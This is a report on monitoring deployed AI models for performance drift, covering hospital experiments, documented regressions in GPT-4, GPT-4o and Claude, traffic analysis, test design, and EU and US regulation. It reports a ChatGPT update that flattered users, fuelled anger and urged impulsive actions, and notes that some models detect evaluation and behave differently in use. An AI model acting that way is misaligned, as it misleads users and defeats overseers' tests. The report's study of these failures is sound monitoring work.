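Hospitals with more money, more skill or a parent system monitor more, but these advantages tend to occur together, so the surveys cannot show which matters most. Cost is a problem even for the best-equipped hospitals. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer found the cost of maintaining clinical AI to be "far higher" than expected. The monitoring work is also growing. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI in 2025 applied it to an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed,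 and each use may require tracking a different outcome with a different test.

An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers would recruit hospitals that use predictive models but do not monitor them regularly, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would receive a grant for monitoring, the second would receive free software and an analyst's help, and the third would be paid only after submitting accuracy figures. The fourth would receive nothing until the study ended.

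If hospitals mainly lack money, the grant should be enough. If they lack skill, the analyst should help more than a grant of equal value, because a small hospital may be unable to hire one even with the money. If they lack incentive, the grant and the analyst should change little, but payment for results should have a large effect, at least in hospitals that already have the staff.

If 38% of the untreated hospitals began monitoring on their own, the researchers would need about 97 hospitals in each group to detect a rise to 58% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. They should measure monitoring from dated reports rather than another questionnaire. Each hospital's report would have to give the number of cases, the definition of the outcome and the accuracy found, and the hospital would have to show what it did when the result was poor.

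Developers need a different test because many lack data on outcomes. Some vendors have contracts that give them customers' results. An auditor could ask these vendors for their last four quarterly accuracy figures at each site. If most could produce them, other vendors probably do not monitor because they lack data. If vendors with the data and enough staff had never calculated the figures, the more likely obstacle would be a lack of motivation.

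## How general-purpose models change the question

A vendor sells a risk model for one task and may leave it unchanged for years. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, lets customers choose the task and may change the model or the software around it while they are using it. An operator therefore has to watch for changes in the model as well as in its own cases.

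Suppose one of the 40 hospitals pays to use a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. For each message, the hospital's software sends the text and a prompt containing the hospital's instructions through an API to the developer's servers, which send back an answer. Unlike the vendor of the risk model, the developer receives the live inputs automatically. But it may not be allowed to use them, and it probably never learns which patients turned out to need urgent care.

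### What the developer receives and what it may read

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, collects obstacles to monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. According to one paper, developers do not know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and tell them. According to another, activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. The report does not measure how common these obstacles are, and it lists who should monitor as an open question.

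The hospital knows what the answers are for and can find out what happened to the patients, but it knows almost nothing about the general-purpose model's training data. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) calls the text used to train such models opaque. Disclosing the training data might also help less than it would with a risk model. A risk model's vendor can warn that only 400 of its training patients were over 90, but no simple count would tell a hospital whether a language model can handle messages about a new drug.

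The division of knowledge depends on how the hospital gets the model.

| Arrangement | What the model's developer sees | What the hospital sees | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uses a personal chat account | The conversation, within its privacy rules | Often nothing | Developer |
| The hospital rents the model over an API | Requests and answers, though it may be barred from reading or keeping them | Requests, answers and, later, outcomes | Developer |
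| The hospital buys a tool from a firm that rents the model | The firm's requests, perhaps without knowing which hospital sent them | The tool's results, but perhaps not the prompt or the model version | Developer; the firm can also change the prompt or switch models |
| The hospital downloads the model and runs it | Nothing | Everything except the training data | Hospital |

Personal accounts worried some of the NIST workshop participants, because an organisation cannot monitor tools that it does not know its staff are using.

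In the last arrangement, the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone can run a copy. The developer can't see how these copies are used or how users change them through further training. The hospital's copy stays the same until the hospital replaces it, and the hospital can use monitoring methods that need the model's internal values. The hospital is also responsible for the servers and software that run the model, which can introduce faults of their own.

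### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An update changes the model f in the earlier formula for performance, M = g(f, p), but leaves the data p the same, so it is not strictly a distribution shift. The operator still sees the same symptom, a fall in accuracy, and the input distribution does shift for any software that takes the model's answers as its input.

The best-known measurements come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The first version of their paper drew press coverage, including Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, which reported that GPT-4 had correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June.

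However, all 500 numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tried 500 composite numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they reported that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model had changed its guess without losing any ability.

The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and it still reports a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. This may not be a real loss of skill. The composites were random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of such composites end in an even digit or a 5, so a rule that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. (Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors to prevent this shortcut.) The March version may have done more than apply such a rule,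 since Chen and colleagues read its working on eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound.

The results on programming tasks are more useful to an operator. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. They had not run this check for the first version of the paper, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the evaluation penalised the model for trying to be helpful.

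So the code had improved, which would have helped a person reading it in a chat window. But a company whose software ran the answers directly would have found that nine in ten failed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, accept that a change in behaviour alone can break a customer's product. An update can also repair a product by accident. A question-answering program in the study went from 1% exact matches to 38%, partly because the March version had not kept to the format the program expected.

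Users noticed first in this case too. Many had complained for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and OpenAI had denied degrading it. Chen and colleagues could test for changes without OpenAI's help because the company still offered both versions of the model. Any operator could have done the same with its own questions. Changes that come without a new version number are harder to investigate.

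### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The first warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, some of whom said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

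After the release, the signal came from complaints, which VentureBeat (2025) describes as widespread. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

User ratings helped to cause the fault, because the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial users' approval then helped to hide it. A hospital could make the same mistake if it monitored its message system by asking patients whether they liked the replies.

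OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes did not include enough information about the changes.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A model can also give worse answers when nobody has updated it. In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had gotten worse. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and wrote, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

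In August 2025, something similar to drift happened in the systems that deliver the model's answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The second made servers occasionally choose very unlikely words, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, and sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

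Users noticed the faults in Claude first, from its answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says they began to report worse or inconsistent answers in August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that the problems went unnoticed inside the company for too long. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

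Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may show nothing wrong. The complaints were also confusing, since each fault produced different symptoms on different machines. Complaints increased sharply on 29 August, just after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. The change sent many more requests to the wrong machines, but Anthropic had no clear way to link online complaints to recent changes in its systems and did not immediately see the connection.

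Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic says in its report, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, that its internal controls limit how and when engineers can look at conversations, especially those users have not reported. Engineers therefore could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Although the bad answers had all passed through Anthropic's systems, its engineers depended on customers to point them out.

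The routing fault's effect on customers depended on where they bought access to the model, so two hospitals using the same model and prompt could have been affected quite differently. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, up from 0.8% at the start. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, and below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The second change matters more for this kind of fault, because a test on a separate, healthy server cannot detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong server.

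### Changes around the model

Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic could confirm it, this time in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. A bug then made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its text short, which made its code worse.

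Customers began complaining in early March, and Fortune (2026) quotes an executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems, partly because staff were using a different build from the public, as InfoQ (2026) also notes. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

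The API was unaffected, so a hospital that sent its own prompts directly to the model would have noticed nothing. Each layer a developer adds between the model and the customer, such as a default setting or a memory feature, is another place where changes can occur.

Some changes are intentional and hard for the customer to see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's description of a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that makes the model less effective at helping to develop leading language models. The safeguard works by methods such as altering the prompt, rather than by switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An affected customer could mistake the limit for a fault or for a change in its own requests.

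### Why tests on the inputs are hard for free text

Changes in the customer's own requests still matter, but they are difficult to measure in free text. The two-sample tests described earlier can directly compare the risk model's inputs, which are columns such as age and glucose, but a patient's message has no such columns. An analyst can convert messages to embeddings and compare those, but "the chest pain has gone" and "the chest pain has not gone" would probably have very similar embeddings. A new appointment system would fill the messages with new words and could set off an alarm even if the messages were no harder to sort.

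The hospital would also have to separate the message from the prompt. If the prompt is 800 words long and a typical message is 40, most of the text in every request is identical, and comparing whole requests could miss a change in the messages.

A developer's total traffic can change greatly even when no existing customer's requests have changed, for example when an airline signs up and starts sending a million requests a day. Comparing requests with the training data would not reveal much either, because the developer assembled that data to cover almost everything, not to match one customer's task.

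### Clio and the analysis of traffic

One solution is to sort conversations into categories and count how many fall into each. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A language model first extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. The system converts the topic descriptions to embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering method. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Analysts can also see how fast a group is growing, or how often the deployed model refuses requests in it.

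Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Anthropic has used it to look for unexpected problems when launching new features and before major world events.

To protect privacy, Clio prompts the model to leave out personal details, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the summaries at the end. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no group that exposed private data. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since shown that summaries of this kind can leak private information.

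Clio's rule on small groups seriously limits its use for monitoring shift. If one hospital's messages change because it has opened a children's clinic, Clio is designed to drop the group of messages that shows the change, since they all come from a single account. Tamkin and colleagues treat details that could identify even a 15-person business as private. The published results also leave out business customers, including everyone who uses the API. They show how individuals use Claude, so Anthropic can learn little from them about whether its model still suits a hospital's task.

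Topic counts also cannot show whether the answers were right. A rise in refusals or repeated questions might suggest a problem, but the developer would need the operator to confirm it.

The hospital could use the same approach on its own messages, without needing a minimum number of accounts. It might have a model label each message by topic, language and the patient's apparent age group, then compare each label's share of messages from week to week. As with the definition of sepsis, it would have to keep the labelling model and its instructions the same throughout.

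### A fixed test set

Repeating the same test cases is probably the most useful check an operator can run on a rented model, though it reveals almost nothing about a frozen risk model. If a rented model's answers change by more than their usual variation, the model or the software around it has changed.

The hospital might take 500 past messages, have two nurses agree on the right answer to each, and send the messages through its normal connection every week. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the hospital should first run the set twice on one day to measure this variation. When Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, 3% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than chance variation would explain.

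Comparing the answers case by case makes the test more sensitive. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June, while 12.2% of its answers changed. On a set of 500, the score would fall from 433 to 412. If those were two separate samples, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, which falls short of significance at the 5% level. But the questions are the same. Of the 61 changed answers, up to 41 could be newly wrong and 20 newly right, and the test for paired results uses only these:

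z = (41 − 20) / √(41 + 20) ≈ 2.7

A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The hospital could also examine the 41 newly wrong answers, and might find that most came from one kind of message.

Some of the best signals can be measured without knowing the correct answers. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. On the opinion survey, the share of questions it answered fell from 98% to 22%. A program that records the length of replies, the rate of refusals and the share of answers in the expected format would have detected both changes and the broken code.

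A fixed test set is much less likely to catch faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, about four of the hospital's 500 test requests would have gone to the wrong server. Even in the worst hour, only 80 would have. If the wrong server gave a bad answer to one in ten of those 80, the hospital would have seen eight extra errors, and only if it ran the test in that hour. Users found the fault because thousands of them were sending requests all the time.

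The choice of test questions also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list three hard problems in evaluating language models. The result may depend on the exact wording of the prompt, the test may not measure what it claims to (as with the 500 primes), and the model may have seen the questions in training. An operator has an advantage because it only needs to test its own prompt and task, and it can keep its test messages private. It must still send them to the developer's servers each week, so the contract should forbid the developer from training on them.

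If a developer offers dated versions, the hospital can stay on one and test the next before moving. In 2023 OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, so staying on one only postpones the change. It also doesn't protect against server faults.

### Grading live answers

The fixed set cannot show that the hospital's patients have started writing about something new, so someone also has to grade a sample of current answers. Using both checks helps locate a fault. If the score on the fixed set drops, the hospital should ask the developer what changed. If that score holds steady while the live answers get worse, the cause is more likely a change in the patients' messages, although a rare server fault could produce the same pattern.

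Human graders are slow and expensive, and Rao and colleagues quote a warning that people may not be able to keep up with large-scale live monitoring. Many operators therefore use a second language model as the grader, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". This model also makes mistakes, which weaken the test more than one might expect.

Suppose the sorting model gets 4% of messages wrong. The grader catches 80% of the wrong answers but also marks 5% of the right ones as wrong. It will report an error rate of

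0.80 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.08

If the true error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the reported rate rises only from 8% to 11%. To detect that increase with 80% power, the hospital needs about 1,500 graded answers from before the change and 1,500 from after it. A perfect grader would need only about 550 from each period. A nurse who takes two minutes per answer would spend about 18 hours grading each set of 550, so grading with the model may still be cheaper.

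The grader can also drift. If its developer updates it and it starts marking 8% of right answers as wrong instead of 5%, the reported error rate rises to 11% even though the sorting model is as good as before. The hospital can guard against this by keeping a few hundred answers that people have already graded and having the grader mark them again each time. If its marks on those answers change, the grader has changed. The hospital can also use these answers to measure the grader's two error rates, then estimate the sorting model's true error rate with the formula given earlier for label shift.

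Complaints are still worth collecting because they were often the first sign of a fault, but they are a poor measure of how common the fault is. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

### Agents

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes. Suppose the hospital's agent reads a message, checks the patient's record, finds a free appointment, books it and writes a reply, taking 20 steps in all. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the agent completes 67% of tasks. If the rate per step drops to 97%, it completes 54%. A decline too small to notice in single answers can therefore be obvious in finished tasks. (Real agents lose less than this, because they can correct some of their own mistakes.)

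Finished tasks are harder to test repeatedly, though. According to one paper that Rao and colleagues cite, both the agent and its environment can change. An update to the booking system could make the agent fail even if the model and the messages stay the same. For its tests, the hospital would need a copy of the booking system that it restores to the same state before each run. Workshop participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring long agent tasks.

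Short tests can miss faults that appear only over time. Claude Code's memory bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed it. A hospital's tests should therefore include some long and interrupted tasks. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they are being evaluated and may behave differently in use, so the tests should also resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.

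With an agent, the developer may see every request to the model and still miss a failure. If the agent books the wrong clinic and writes a confirmation, the text on the developer's servers looks like a success. The error appears in the hospital's appointment system, perhaps only when the patient arrives.

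## What the law requires of each party

European and US law on medical AI gives developers the main duty to monitor, even though operators usually hold the outcome data. US bank supervisors instead expect banks to monitor the models they buy. A monitoring duty is most likely to work if the responsible party can get the data and act on the result, but few current rules meet that test.

### The operator's duties under the EU AI Act

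The EU's AI Act has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. Others are products, including many medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the resulting text.

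Under Article 26(4), a hospital that controls a system's input data must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. This would cover an error in the glucose conversion if the hospital does the conversion itself. The duty is harder to apply when a hospital's patients have become older, because the hospital can't choose its patients and its data represent them well. The model may still be unsuitable if the developer didn't design it for such patients, but the hospital can judge this only from what the developer discloses.

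Article 26(5) requires the hospital to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The developer writes those instructions, so it largely decides how much monitoring the hospital has to do. If the instructions require a monthly comparison of flags with diagnoses, the hospital must do it, but if they only require staff to watch for error messages, the hospital could probably comply without ever measuring accuracy.

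The hospital must also inform the developer "where relevant". If it has reason to think the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and tell the authorities and the developer or distributor. It must report a serious incident, such as a death, immediately. These duties suit sudden failures better than gradual ones, because a hospital often cannot tell which missed cases a shift has caused.

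Under Article 26(6), the hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. Developers have the same duty for logs under their control. Six months is short for any check that depends on outcomes, which in breast screening can take three years to arrive. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could reasonably expect a screening service to keep its logs for longer. But the Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A hospital's log might therefore omit the inputs needed to investigate a shift.

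### Data that operators "may" provide

Article 72 contains the developer's main monitoring duty. The developer must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 72(2), these data "may be provided by deployers" or the developer may collect them from other sources, but the article does not oblige the hospital to supply them.

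Suppose the vendor asks its 40 hospitals how many patients had the disease and how many of those the model flagged, and 30 do not reply. Article 72 gives the vendor no right to the figures. The ten hospitals that replied have a combined 2,500 patients with the disease each year, which might be enough to reveal a general fall in sensitivity from 80% to 78%, but the vendor would learn nothing about a local fault at any of the other 30.

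Article 26(5) narrows this gap a little by requiring operators to inform developers where relevant. However, it refers back to Article 72, which leaves supplying data optional. The requirement also applies more naturally to problems a hospital has already found than to routine figures, and a hospital that never compares flags with diagnoses will have no problems to report.

A developer could try to get the data it lacks by asking for it in the system's instructions, since Article 26(1) of the EU AI Act obliges operators to use a system in accordance with them. For example, it could ask a hospital for quarterly counts of sick and flagged patients. The hospital might object that sending data to the developer is not part of using the system, so a contract would be safer. Either way, a developer that asks for more data than its competitors may lose sales.

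Data protection law still applies to anything the hospital sends. The July amendments added Article 4a, which lets developers and operators process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could use such data to check whether a model misses more patients in one ethnic group. But the article forbids passing those data to other parties, so the hospital can't rely on it to share the patients' records with the vendor.

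The amendments also weakened the rules on monitoring plans. The European Commission was originally meant to adopt a binding template and a list of what each plan must include, but now it has to publish only guidance with a voluntary template. The European Union explained that this would let developers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. As a result, no common rule will require a plan to say how the developer will obtain outcomes, or from how many hospitals.

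### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The Act gives different recipients different information.

| Recipient | What the developer must provide | Article |
|---|---|---|
| An operator that uses the system as sold | Instructions with expected accuracy and known circumstances that could affect it | 13 |
| A company or hospital that takes over the developer's legal role | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing | 25(2) |
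| A firm that builds a supplier's model or component into its own high-risk system | Information and technical access that the two agree in writing | 25(4) |
| A market surveillance authority | Documentation and the training, validation and test data, as far as its tasks require | 74(12) |

Article 13 would require a vendor to disclose a weakness like the second Epic sepsis model's dependence on an early blood count. But the instructions must include relevant information about the training data, and the system's performance for particular groups, only "when appropriate". A vendor with very few training patients over 90 might decide that a breakdown by age was not appropriate. Article 13 also does not explicitly require the vendor to provide the histograms or embeddings that would let a hospital run a two-sample test.

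Article 25(2) contains the explicit duty to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but ordinary operators do not benefit from it. The duty applies when another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that retrained a vendor's model might become a provider in this way, and it would then also take on the developer's duties, including monitoring under Article 72.

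This could apply to a hospital that used a general-purpose chat assistant to triage emergency patients. The assistant's developer would normally have to help the hospital meet its new duties, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of use might be enough. The hospital would then have to monitor the system as a developer must, without knowing the model as well as its developer does.

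Article 25(4) is more useful to a firm that rents a language model and builds it into a high-risk product, because the model's supplier must agree in writing what help it will give. The July amendments made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. But the product's hospital customers are not parties to the written agreement and still depend on the instructions.

Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act in each country, are the only outsiders with a general right to see the training data. Operators must cooperate with them, so an authority could in principle compare a vendor's training data with a hospital's live cases. It would probably do this only if it had reason to suspect a breach, so this power does not replace routine monitoring.

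Developers of medical devices may end up with fewer disclosure duties than the Act now contains. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in those cases. It could therefore limit the disclosure rules in Articles 13 and 25, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

### When the EU duties begin

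Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the need for more guidance.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
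| 2 August 2028 | Most duties for high-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

It is less clear when Article 72 starts to apply. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a legal tracker entry from Digital Policy Alert, treats the article as having applied to makers of medical devices and some other products since 2 August 2026. The official text formally supports this, because the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), while Article 72 is in Chapter IX and so follows the general start date. Before the amendments, the rule that makes such products high-risk "and the corresponding obligations" were due to start in August 2027. The amendments deleted those words, which is presumably why the tracker describes the monitoring duty as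 brought forward.

In practice, Article 72 probably binds hardly any developer yet. It concerns high-risk systems, but the amendments postponed most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. They also postponed the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. And under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the postponed rules begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every system on sale today falls into that category. (The separate monitoring duty under EU device law already applies.)

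Under the amending regulation, a developer can keep selling new copies of a system exempt under Article 111(2) as long as its design stays the same. A frozen model first sold in 2025 could therefore lose accuracy throughout the 2030s without coming under the high-risk rules. Retraining it might count as a significant change and make all of those rules apply, which gives the vendor a reason not to retrain an ageing model. Systems intended for public authorities, possibly including public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

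### US device law

In the US, the FDA's quality-system rules require the existing controls that device makers cite, such as complaint handling. Since February 2026, these rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must also submit the problem reports that go into the FDA's MAUDE database. For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can order a manufacturer to conduct a surveillance study after release. These orders are the agency's most direct way to require performance data, but they cover particular devices and do not create a general duty to watch for shift.

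Hospitals have a much narrower duty. They must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer alone. The device rules do not require them to measure a model's accuracy, keep its logs or send outcomes to the vendor. If a model's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the hospital would have to file a report only if someone linked a particular death or serious injury to the device.

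The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices goes further than the binding rules. It describes a monitoring plan in which the manufacturer sets out how it will collect and analyse performance data, look for the causes of changes, release updates and inform users. This would cover most of what a developer needs to do. However, FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and this guidance is addressed to manufacturers, so it cannot oblige a hospital to provide the outcome data the plan depends on.

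The rules on planned changes have a firmer legal basis. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and the risks they could create. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

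A vendor could, for instance, get permission in advance to retrain its model on more patients over 90, as long as sensitivity in younger patients did not fall. But that permission would not give the vendor a right to the hospital data that would show when retraining was needed.

### Training data behind health-record software

Some hospitals get predictive models as part of their health-record software. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required companies seeking certification for such software to describe the predictive models they supplied. The description had to cover about 30 items, including how the developer chose the training patients, how well those patients represented the intended population, how the model performed in tests, and how often the developer checked that the model remained valid.

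This was more specific than Article 13 of the EU Act and close to the reference summary that a hospital needs, but it had two weaknesses. A software company could state that some information, including the model's validity on local data, was unavailable. And if the model came from another firm, the software company had to give the hospital a place to record the details but did not have to obtain them.

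In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation. A hospital that wants the information would do better to ask for it in the contract than rely on the federal rule. The largest hospital systems can probably insist on such a term, but a small independent hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

### Banks and the models they buy

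On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance that told US banks to monitor purchased models. They also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

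The new guidance keeps the main principle that a bank buying a model should understand its design, development data and performance, and should compare its predictions with outcomes to check that it remains accurate and suitable. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they apply the same principles anyway. By contrast, the American Hospital Association argued that the opacity of "black box" models was a reason for vendors to do the monitoring.

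The bank can often act on its findings without the vendor. Suppose a purchased model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default within a year, and 5% do. The bank can apply an "overlay" (an adjustment to the model's output) or lend less to that group until it has a better model. The guidance mentions overlays and redevelopment as possible responses to poor performance. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning review by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. A hospital committee that oversees AI could use the same three criteria.

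The 2011 guidance also told banks to expect vendors to monitor their own products and share the results with customers. The 2026 version omits this. A bank can still negotiate for those results, but it can no longer cite its supervisor's expectations when a vendor refuses. The change matters most for faults that can be detected only by comparing many banks.

The guidance also has limited force and scope. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) formally addresses every institution the agency supervises, but the text generally excludes smaller banks unless their models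 pose unusual risks. It also excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank that rents a language model to answer customers has to work out its own controls.

### Where duty, data and power meet

| Regime | Who must monitor | Who has the outcomes | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer; operator as far as the instructions require | Mostly the operator | Operator can stop use; developer can retrain or recall |
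| US device law | Developer, largely through complaints and incident reports | Mostly the operator | Operator can stop use; developer can retrain or recall |
| US rule on health-record software | Neither; the developer only had to describe its monitoring | Mostly the operator | Operator can stop use; developer can retrain |
| US bank guidance | Operator, without an enforceable duty | Operator | Operator can adjust the output or stop use; developer can retrain |

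The bank guidance comes closest to placing duty, data and power with one party, but it has little legal force. It would also be hard to copy in medicine, where the patient bears most of the harm from a missed case and the hospital may have no analyst.

The EU's approach is more enforceable and gives both parties duties, so a modest change could close its main gap. The law could require operators to send developers a few counts on request, such as the number of patients flagged and the number later diagnosed. Small hospitals would need help, since the counts are only as accurate as the diagnoses behind them. In return, developers could be required to tell every operator about the failure modes that Article 25 now reserves for organisations taking over the developer's role.

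The gap is widest in US device law, where the manufacturer has duties but no right to the data, and the hospital that holds the data doesn't have to analyse them. The FDA cannot easily close this gap through guidance for manufacturers. Medicare could make reporting a condition of payment, as Price proposes, or hospitals and vendors could close the gap by contract. A contract could also set a deadline for the vendor to respond when a hospital reports a fall in accuracy.
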